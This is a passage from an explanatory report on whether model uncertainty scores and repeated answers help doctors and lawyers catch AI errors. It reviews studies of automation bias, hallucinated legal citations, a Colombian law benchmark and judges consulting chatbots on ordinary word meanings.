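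An individual patient's outcome is also weak evidence of whether a treatment was the right choice, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients sometimes died, but heart attacks kill people anyway, so doctors couldn't tell from these deaths that some of the drugs were harmful. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo, found that two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths. A few years earlier, a panel might well have graded a recommendation for either drug as correct, and a system calibrated on those grades would have had a low error rate despite recommending drugs that increased deaths.

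A hospital can at least measure how much its standard depends on which experts it chose. Two experts can grade each answer separately before discussing it, and the hospital can report their rate of disagreement alongside the error rate. If biopsies, trial results or rulings later become available, it can regrade the affected answers and estimate how often the panel was wrong.

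## What clinicians and other users do with confident advice

A hospital that grades a sample of answers may find that 5% of those with a low uncertainty score are wrong. How many of these errors reach patients depends on whether doctors look the answers up, compare them with their own judgement, or simply act on them.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even when the advice is wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it among users of software that supports clinical decisions. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes a superseded drug because the system recommended it. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the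 system didn't flag. For example, a doctor who is used to automatic warnings about drug interactions may overlook an interaction that triggers no warning.

When a model gives wrong advice with a low uncertainty score, a doctor may follow it, partly because the warning that should have prompted a check is missing.

### Where the checking goes

An uncertainty score helps doctors spend their limited time on doubtful answers, but this leaves less time to catch errors the system makes consistently, which usually get a low score. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers. Of the 800 with low uncertainty, 40 are wrong, and of the 200 with high uncertainty, 80 are wrong. If doctors check only the high-uncertainty answers and notice every error in them, they catch 80 errors and miss 40.

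| What the doctor checks | Answers checked | High-uncertainty errors missed | Low-uncertainty errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all answers, with no score | 500 | 40 | 20 |
| All high-uncertainty answers and a tenth of the rest | 280 | 0 | 36 |
| All high-uncertainty answers and 300 of the rest | 500 | 0 | 25 |

The score is a clear improvement overall. In the second row, the doctor misses 36 errors instead of 60 and does little more than half the work. But the number of missed low-uncertainty errors rises from 20 to 36. Even a doctor who still makes the original 500 checks misses 25 of these errors. If low scores also make doctors less critical of the answers they do check, they will miss more.

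Models sometimes give no warning that a case is unusual. Maximin Lange, who tests language models on medical cases with colleagues at King's College London and MIT, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that a model would make a fluent recommendation for a patient unlike those in its training data, with the same numeric confidence as for a textbook case. Doctors may also be less likely to check advice that is hard to verify. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

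### Experiments that displayed confidence

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to displayed confidence by asking 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants first answered each puzzle alone. They then saw advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence, from what appeared to be an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on ten puzzles and wrong on ten.

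The label matched the advice on eight puzzles, meaning that right advice was labelled high or wrong advice was labelled low. It was misleading on seven puzzles and "medium" on the other five. Between the first and final answers, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) when the label matched and by 2 points (0 to 4) when it was misleading.

Fregosi and colleagues call a confidence label "calibrated" when it fits the answer, but even a perfectly calibrated system is wrong on about ten of every 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence. In this experiment, each of those ten would count as miscalibrated, as would every consistent error presented with high confidence. Better calibration can make the stated error rate accurate, but the experiment suggests that people will still tend to follow wrong answers labeled with high confidence.

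The researchers measured automation bias with an odds ratio comparing how often participants gave up a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. The ratio was 0.46 when the wrong advice was labelled high-confidence and 0.14 when it was labelled low-confidence. But participants were also more likely to stick with a wrong answer despite right advice when the label was low. A similar ratio for this error was 5.96 with a low label and 0.53 with a high one. Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice, by 2.48 to 1.87 on a four-point scale. Whether the label fitted the advice made much less difference to these ratings (2.21 against 2.09).

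All the advice had a label, so the experiment can't show whether labelled advice is better than unlabelled advice. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same labels. Some of the 18-point difference may therefore come from the puzzles themselves.

Uncertainty scores from a real model did not improve participants' accuracy in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026). The researchers gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, along with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a percentage for the whole answer, a percentage for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words. The percentages came from the model's own statements, and the shading came from its token probabilities.

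| Uncertainty shown for | Final answers right | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed with the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 83% | 52% |
| The whole answer | 62% | 77% | 55% |
| Each reasoning step | 65% | 82% | 52% |
| Each word | 65% | 89% | 57% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Word-level shading significantly increased agreement overall, from 67% to 73%, but the increase was similar for right and wrong answers, so the shading didn't help people tell them apart.

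Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. Those who saw uncertainty for each reasoning step followed a link on about 32% of questions and searched on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for those who saw none. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the display to judge the answer instead of looking elsewhere. If so, a detailed display could harm users when the model makes the same error consistently, because an outside source is often the only way to discover such errors. But the three displays also differed in layout and in how the scores were computed, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences in results.

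### Withholding the doubtful answers

Selective answering spares users from interpreting a score, because the system shows no answer when it is too uncertain. Developers who simulate its benefits usually assume that a doctor who sees no answer will decide as if there were no system. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians.

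The clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was contributing to it. Each clinician assessed three patients without predictions and then six with them. The predictions came from a model trained on X-rays, laboratory results and other patient data, not from a language model. One group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the system withheld some and displayed the message "the model defers to you" instead.

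The researchers selected the withheld predictions because they were mostly wrong, not because the model had low confidence in them. The model's average accuracy on these 28 predictions was 10%. The table shows how the clinicians did on the same 28 judgements.

| | No model | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diagnosed a condition that was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
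| Missed a condition that was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the bad predictions brought accuracy nearly back to its original level, but it changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. In relative terms, they missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than they did without the model. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

Clinicians in the group with withheld predictions had to confirm, after assessing the three patients alone, that they understood that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the condition was present. Jabbour and colleagues think some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. If so, withholding predictions to prevent errors of commission would have caused errors of omission.

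A filter based on an uncertainty score would also miss errors that Jabbour and colleagues' filter caught. They could withhold the wrong predictions because they knew the right diagnoses. A hospital that withheld answers with high semantic entropy would remove many confabulations but still show errors the model makes consistently. The middle column of the table applies to those errors.

### A traffic light from three models

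A better score might help doctors catch some of these errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in using AI assessed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

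One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a colour-coded confidence rating for each recommendation, averaged over three language models from different families. According to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah (2026), the rating was red if the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green at 100%. Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning, and Qazi and colleagues found that the group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

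This is the best evidence here that a displayed score can improve doctors' decisions. But the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure, since the same physicians saw both. The errors were also easier to catch than many real ones, because the researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's recommendations and the three rating models had no particular tendency to make the same mistakes. When a model produces an error itself, models from other families often share it, as Kohli and Gorbett and colleagues found. A traffic light based on such models might turn green for the errors that most need a warning.

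### Wrong advice without a score

Most experiments on automation bias give people wrong advice without varying the displayed confidence. They can show how readily doctors follow a bad answer, but not how much more readily they would follow it if it came with a low uncertainty score.

Qazi and colleagues ran such a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use ordinary medical resources as well as recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

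Physicians offered unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered recommendations with errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians in the first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the second. Reading the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did so.

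The loss may simply be the effect of bad information, whatever its source. No group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so we can't tell whether physicians deferred to the software more than they would have deferred to a person. There was also no group without recommendations, so the 14 points combine the harm from three wrong recommendations with the missing benefit of three right ones.

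The patient's risk is the same whether doctors are especially trusting of machines or would follow any plausible source, but the reason matters when a hospital chooses a remedy. Training doctors to distrust AI might help in the first case. In the other, it would be more useful to add a second source that doesn't share the first one's error.

Explanations may not be enough to protect doctors from biased predictions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that in an earlier study led by Jabbour, clinicians who saw systematically biased predictions were right 61.7% of the time. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

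### When a citation seems to support the answer

Medical systems increasingly show the documents behind an answer so that doctors can check it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (August 2026) tested what physicians do with these documents. They built a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers with citations. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each used it on 16 multiple-choice questions.

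For each question, a physician first answered alone. The physician then saw the system's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

The citations were useful evidence on the whole. Three physicians rated 192 questions. The system was right on 92.9% of those where most of the physicians thought at least one passage supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the rest. Physicians were therefore right to give supported answers more weight. The table shows the outcomes when the physician and the system disagreed and one of them was right.

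| Situation | No citation seemed to support the system | At least one seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| System right, physician at first wrong: physician corrected the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| System wrong, physician at first right: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support the wrong advice, and in 2 of 25 cases when there was no such citation. A cited passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and physicians seem to have stopped trusting their own correct judgement because of such passages.

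The second row contains only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 53% for the 34.8% figure and about 79% to 100% for the 92% figure. A large difference is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain. The cause is also uncertain, because the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already doubted their original answer or found the wrong answer convincing might have been more likely both to rate the passage as supportive and to change their answer.

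Low uncertainty scores and supporting citations usually accompany right answers, so people learn to rely on them, but both can also accompany wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues suggest that confidence scores may influence doctors as citations did, but their study didn't include confidence scores. If a system that displayed both found an old guideline and repeated its advice every time, users would see two apparent reasons to believe an outdated recommendation.

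### Experience, and who answers first

Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, a smaller but still very large drop.

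More training also helped in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents. The simulation used written descriptions instead of images, and its authors say a larger study should confirm the result.

Doctors did much better in a dermatology study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. All participants saw an image-recognition model's prediction and its confidence, and some also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

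Lay participants judged whether a photograph showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The model was right on 10 of the 12 images each person saw. When participants saw only the prediction and its confidence, their accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points when the model was right and fell by 14.6 when it was wrong. When they also saw the language model's explanation, the gain grew to 13.4 points and the loss to 21.1.

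The physicians' accuracy held up when the model was wrong, even with a written explanation. But they had to name the disease from a photograph without a list of options, which was a much harder task than the lay people's. Unaided, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, while the lay people were right 69.7% of the time, so the physicians had few correct answers that wrong advice could change.

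A comparison with 320 medical students is fairer, because they did the same task as the physicians. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, the students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more often than the physicians did. This suggests that experience matters, but it doesn't establish that doctors would resist wrong advice on questions they usually get right.

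People in both groups, even the physicians, did worse with a wrong prediction if they saw it before forming their own view. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that it might be more effective to make users commit to a diagnosis before they see the system's suggestion.

Participants in both the Fregosi et al. and Chanda et al. studies answered before seeing the advice. In everyday use, a doctor often types a question and reads the reply without first writing down an answer, so deference could be greater than either study measured.

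### The average gain and the added errors

Most of these results can support a case for or against assistance, because it often makes people more accurate on average but also causes errors they would not have made alone. Which effect is larger depends on how often the advice is wrong.

Xu and colleagues' figures for lay people who saw written explanations can illustrate this. If a share w of the advice is wrong, the average change in accuracy is

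13.4 × (1 − w) − 21.1 × w percentage points.

In the study, one sixth of the advice was wrong (w = 1/6), which gives a gain of 7.7 points. The gain disappears when about 39% of the advice is wrong. If people reacted the same way to a model's consistent answers, they would gain about 11 points at the 6% error rate found for consistent answers to finance questions. They would lose about 3 points at the 48% rate for GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers to hard science questions. Real users might become more sceptical as errors mounted, but only if they found out about the errors.

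The average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. If each decision had concerned a different patient, 23 people would have received a wrong answer from a doctor who was right at first. The overall result could be less favorable if the new errors were more dangerous than the corrected ones, but the study didn't measure severity.

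A 2026 article in *JAMA* argues that doctors follow these systems too little. Its authors, who include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health-technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, predict that AI alone could outperform both doctors and doctors using AI, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. In its summary of the argument, epocrates cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combining humans and AI improved results when the humans were better than the model.

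Chanda and colleagues' data give this argument some support. The counts in their paper imply that the system was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so always copying its answer would have produced 92 errors. The physicians made 215 errors on their own and 128 after seeing its advice. More of these 128 errors came from keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice (61) than from abandoning a right answer after wrong advice (17).

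But those were examination questions for which the system's search had found enough relevant text, and it had failed to do so for more than half of the original collection. The result provides little evidence about patients whose problem the guidelines don't cover, or about a hospital that has loaded an old edition. And doctors who always copied the answer would repeat all of the system's mistakes, including the 31 that physicians in this study resisted.

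The useful comparison for an uncertainty score is among low-uncertainty answers alone. A hospital needs to know how many right answers and how many wrong ones its doctors accept because of the score, and how serious the resulting errors are, but a rise in average accuracy doesn't show this.

### The missing trials in live care

None of the experiments above showed clinicians an agreement rate or semantic entropy. Fregosi and colleagues scripted their labels, Villavicencio and colleagues showed lay people stated confidence and token probabilities, and the traffic light averaged ratings from three models. The participants also worked on puzzles, written cases, exam questions or images, and were not responsible for a patient.

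Doctors may behave differently in a clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which doctors' notes were statistically indistinguishable whether or not a chatbot had assisted the consultation. This is some evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale. But a doctor could occasionally accept a wrong suggestion without a detectable effect on the notes, and the comparison did not test the effect of showing an uncertainty score.

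To test whether showing doctors the uncertainty score changes how often they follow wrong advice with a low uncertainty score, a trial would need to randomise doctors to see the score or not, then count how many of these errors each group followed. In live care, researchers couldn't ethically insert dangerous errors to speed this up, so they would have to wait for the system to make errors on its own.

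Testing whether showing doctors a low uncertainty score makes them more likely to follow wrong answers takes a large sample. Suppose 5% of low-uncertainty answers are wrong, and doctors follow 50% of those wrong answers when they see no score and 60% when they see one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 390 wrong low-uncertainty answers in each group. That means nearly 8,000 low-uncertainty answers per group, and more if some doctors are much more trusting than others. Researchers would also have to check all of these answers against an outside standard.

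## Repeated answers as evidence in legal work

A lawyer might ask a language model which case supports an argument, how long a client has to sue, or whether ordinary people would call installing a trampoline "landscaping". Court records show whether the case exists and what it decided, and the statutes and precedents in force set the deadline. But the meaning of "landscaping" depends on how people use the word, so agreement among speakers helps make an answer right. How much ten matching answers from a model count as evidence therefore depends on the kind of question.

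### Finding authorities

A citation to a US case gives the parties' names, a volume and page in a series of law reports, the court and the year. A model that invents a case has little basis for producing one combination of these details over another, just as DeepSeek-V3 had no basis for producing one particular date for Adam Kalai's birthday. If it picked at random from 20 volumes and 1,000 pages, two samples would give the same volume and page once in 20,000 tries on average. A famous case appears in the training text many times with the same citation, so the model tends to repeat that citation. Agreement scores should therefore catch many invented citations.

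Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested a similar check on academic references in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They asked models for references, then asked separately who had written each one. The models often gave inconsistent author lists for invented references and correct lists for real ones. Inconsistent answers don't prove that a legal case is invented, though, because a model may name a real but rarely cited case and get its page number wrong.

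The check also requires asking the question in a new conversation each time. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer who had used ChatGPT for research asked it whether one of the cases it had supplied was real, and ChatGPT replied that the case was real. If an invented case is already in the conversation, it influences every sample. Sampling at a temperature near zero can also make a model repeat an invention.

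Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata*. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a database of court decisions about AI errors like theirs. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at an estimated 712 in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the database had more than 2,000 by November 2026 and that most involved people representing themselves. A separate British count, described in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

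These totals aren't error rates, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. They also include only the errors that someone noticed, and an invented case is easier to notice than a real one that is misdescribed.

In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a longer sentence because threatening someone with a gun counted as having "physically restrained" them. But much of the commentary on the case is about a concurring opinion by Judge Kevin Newsom (2024), who argued that the phrase ordinarily requires tangible force. A model trained on that commentary might report Newsom's view as the court's ruling every time it was asked. All ten answers would agree and cite a real case, but a lawyer who relied on them would state the opposite of what the court held.

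Errors of this kind can far outnumber invented citations. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access. On 350 questions that called for written answers, the models cited 5,140 numbered legal provisions, such as articles of a statute. GPT-5.4 graded 53.2% of the citations as correct, 45.2% as real provisions that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% as provisions that didn't exist. A program that only checked whether each provision existed would have caught about 80 of the 2,400 bad citations.

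Legal reviewers checked a sample of answers and agreed with the grader 91% of the time on whether an answer contained a bad citation. Each model answered only once, at temperature 0, so the study can't show how many of the bad citations would have changed if the models had been asked again. The share of invented citations may be higher for US case law, since there are far more decided cases than statutes to confuse.

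The table shows which checks would catch four kinds of citation error.

| Error | Ask the model again | Look up whether the case exists | Read the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Often catches it | Catches it | Catches it, since there is nothing to read |
| Real case, invented quotation | Catches it if the wording varies | Misses it | Catches it |
| Real case, same false description every time | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
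| Real case that a later court overruled | Usually misses it | Misses it | Misses it without a search of later decisions |

These errors appear together in court filings. Charlotin's database records one invented case and four misrepresented ones in a single British immigration matter. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute in which opposing counsel pointed out invented quotations in a brief. The lawyer who had filed the brief then submitted a corrected version that dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

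Legal research tools reduce the risk of invented cases by retrieving real documents before they answer, but they can still retrieve the wrong case or misread the right one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in tests of products including Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Suppliers have had time to improve these products since, so the figures are a warning about the method rather than any product's current error rate.

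### The duty to check

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule applies equally to people who represent themselves. Castel was referring to this wording when he wrote in *Mata* that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. Courts have been stricter about filings. UNC Law Library reports that one US state changed its rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying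 on them. Neither a second answer from the same model nor a low uncertainty score is an authoritative source.

Lawyers have a duty to check every citation in a filing, so they can't use uncertainty scores as a hospital might, to check every high-uncertainty answer and only a tenth of the rest. The scores are more useful earlier, when a lawyer has thirty possible cases to read and wants to start with those most likely to exist.

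The duty also covers what a case decided. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered them to pay up to $10,000 in costs after finding "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings in three filings.

People who know about the duty may still not check, and automation bias may affect lawyers as it does doctors. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with law students. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, produced work with deeper analysis but also some hallucinations. Those who used Vincent AI, a research tool that retrieves legal documents, had about as many hallucinations as students working without AI. The students weren't shown uncertainty scores, and practising lawyers with their names on a filing may be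 more careful.

### Stating the rule that applies

A rule can bind a court even when the judges think it is mistaken. In *Deleon*, Newsom and another judge, Robin Rosenbaum, both wrote that two earlier decisions on "physically restrained" were wrong, but they followed those decisions because they controlled the case. Ten model answers that agreed on what the phrase ought to mean would not help a defendant whose court had already decided otherwise.

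Manrique and colleagues' benchmark directly tests whether models know the rules. Law students and the project's legal team wrote 1,042 questions on ten areas of Colombian law, and specialists reviewed them. Of these, 305 were multiple-choice with four options. Each model answered them once, so the table shows agreement between models, not between one model's repeated answers.

| Method | Questions answered correctly |
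|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 75% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models with these accuracies would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was wrong on about 48 questions, and at least one model had the right answer on 43 of those. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

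That 87% probably overstates how similar the models' errors are. It appears to be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, it is automatically 100% when only one model fails and at least 50% when two do. The vote's poor result is better evidence of shared errors because it doesn't depend on how that share is calculated.

Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models in the study by Manrique and colleagues. Someone who picked a model at random would have gained about ten points on average by using the vote instead. Their conclusion that voting doesn't help is true for a lawyer who already knows which model is best.

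Unanimity was stronger evidence than a majority alone. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all 15 were wrong on five. A unanimous answer was therefore right at least 95% of the time, since the models may not have all chosen the same wrong option on those five. But the models were unanimous on at most 100 of the 305 questions. On the other 205, the majority was right about 79% of the time.

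The questions that nearly every model missed show why models can agree on a wrong answer about a legal rule. Some depended on a recent ruling, such as a 2024 Constitutional Court decision that probably came too late to be in the models' training text. Others required a document that the prompt didn't include. Models also tended to choose a specific option when the correct one was "both" or "none of the above". One question that all 15 models missed concerned a point on which Colombian legal writers disagree, so the answer key took a side. A lawyer who saw the 15 models agree on that question would not learn the expected answer or find out that the point was disputed.

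Written answers were much weaker. The researchers scored them from 0 to 1 for factual match with an expert's answer, and no model averaged above 0.451. The score penalises omissions as well as errors, so a low-scoring answer may still be useful. In a blind review of a sample, the human experts judged 41.8% of answers useful to a practising lawyer.

The researchers also had a language model rate how directly each answer addressed the question. Like an uncertainty score, this rating was computed without the expert's answer. Across 11,055 answers, its correlation with correctness was only 0.08, so a lawyer who used it to choose which answers to trust would have done little better than chance.

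### What ordinary words mean

When a statute or contract doesn't define a word, US judges often ask how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. A word's ordinary meaning is what most speakers take it to mean, so speakers as a group can't be wrong about it as they could be about the capital of Kazakhstan. At a Supreme Court hearing, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful approach, as Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) recount in *Prompting from the bench*.

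Some questions of fact also depend on what people generally believe. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Judge Joshua Deahl of the D.C. Court of Appeals used ChatGPT in an animal-cruelty case to test a claim about "common knowledge". He asked whether spending more than an hour in a car when it was 98 degrees Fahrenheit would harm a dog.

Newsom first consulted chatbots in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a 2024 dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". He proposed treating their answers as "additional datapoints" alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools, according to AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*.

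In his *Deleon* concurrence, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase. He put the same question to Claude, and when he repeated it, the answer was slightly different. He wrote that this "rocked me back on my heels a little bit."

The judge asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, in a new chat each time. He reasoned that wildly different answers would suggest a lack of confidence, while a "common core" would make it more likely that a model had the right answer. This is an informal version of semantic entropy in which the judge groups the answers by meaning.

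The 30 answers varied in length and examples, but Newsom found that they consistently described tangible force, applied either by a person's body or by an object such as handcuffs. One explanation he gave for the variation was that chatbots use settings that introduce randomness. He also reasoned that if he asked millions of Americans the same question, their answers would differ in detail but share a common core, which would be the ordinary meaning. He therefore came to see the variation as an advantage. He called the experiment unscientific and gave models only an "auxiliary role".

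Miller, in *Extraordinary Meaning*, proposes developing the method by generating many more answers and sorting them into categories to find patterns.

The answers agreed on typical examples, but the case concerned a borderline one. An answer that restraint "can involve" handcuffs or holding someone down doesn't settle whether pointing a gun counts as restraint. A few answers addressed the limits of the phrase. One from Claude contrasted physical restraint with verbal commands, as did a reply that Newsom's clerk obtained from an OpenAI model at a temperature of zero. Most of the 30 didn't address those limits, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the disputed use than about the ordinary ones. Newsom acknowledged that other researchers had asked models to apply a term to the facts of a case, and that there might be a better question than his.

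### Why repeated samples are not a survey

A poll of 100 people draws on 100 separate experiences of the language, while 100 samples from one model all come from a single probability distribution. Taking more samples gives a better estimate of that distribution, but not of what speakers think. The samples also vary for a different reason than people's answers do. A developer can remove most of the variation between samples by lowering the model's temperature, which doesn't affect how Americans speak.

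In one insurance scenario from Purushothama and colleagues, a policy covered damage from a sudden flow of "water from an internal source". A sculptor filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked and the paint damaged her walls. Only 17% of the people surveyed thought the policy covered her, but GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability of at least 0.85. Sampling GPT-4 a thousand times would measure its preference to within about two percentage points, but a judge would get closer to the public's view by asking a few dozen people.

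A model's distribution could in principle match the speakers'. Newsom pointed out that models learn from an enormous range of ordinary writing, and base models' agreement rates often match their accuracy on factual questions. But Waldon, Schneider and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (2025) that a model asked about a word draws heavily on what people have written about language, such as dictionary entries and forum posts, rather than tallying the word's uses in its training text. Some of that writing about language is wrong.

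When a model is trained as an assistant, its answers also come to reflect the judgements of the people who rate them. In one public dataset, raters gave the second-highest mark for helpfulness to an answer that offered "Ring, Wing, King, and Stung" as rhymes for "flung". Waldon and colleagues also cite Hu and Levy's finding that a model may assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, yet give a conflicting answer when asked directly whether a sentence is good English.

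Small changes in the wording of a question can reverse a model's answer. Waldon and colleagues asked a small model, Ministral 8B, whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping", and its answer was that this could be. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the answer was that this typically was not landscaping. They sampled one answer to each version and present the result only as a demonstration.

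They also report a test by Lee and Egbert, who asked ChatGPT Newsom's landscaping question 100 times. It answered yes 68 times, "could be, but not in the traditional sense" 18 times, and "could be, under certain conditions" 14 times. The semantic entropy of these answers is 0.85 nats. This spread would be a fault if the question had one right answer, but it would be accurate if speakers were divided in the same proportions. Finding out which is the case requires a survey of speakers.

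Purushothama and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 138 insurance scenarios, nine wordings of the question and 15 models. The verdict stayed the same under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Three models gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios when asked the basic yes-or-no question, so their answers were perfectly consistent but gave a judge no information about any particular scenario.

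The headline figure makes the best model look worse than it was. GPT-4 gave the same verdict under at least eight wordings in 68 of the 138 scenarios. Some wordings, such as asking whether one disagrees that someone is not covered, would also confuse people. Most of the other models were small, and several were base models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that much apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score the answers, and that modern models are more robust than earlier work suggested. Purushothama and colleagues scored answers by the probability of the first token, though they checked these scores against the written answers and considered the scores more reliable.

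Even a model that gave the same answer to every wording might not match what people think. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Sobel, Grimmelman and Stein, 2026) calls sensitivity to wording the reliability gap and a mismatch with people's views the epistemic gap. Purushothama and colleagues measured the epistemic gap by comparing models with more than 1,300 US speakers of English, about 30 per scenario. GPT-4 came closest, with probabilities that predicted the majority's verdict 83% of the time, but the researchers had used the human answers to choose the best cut-off. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61% of the time.

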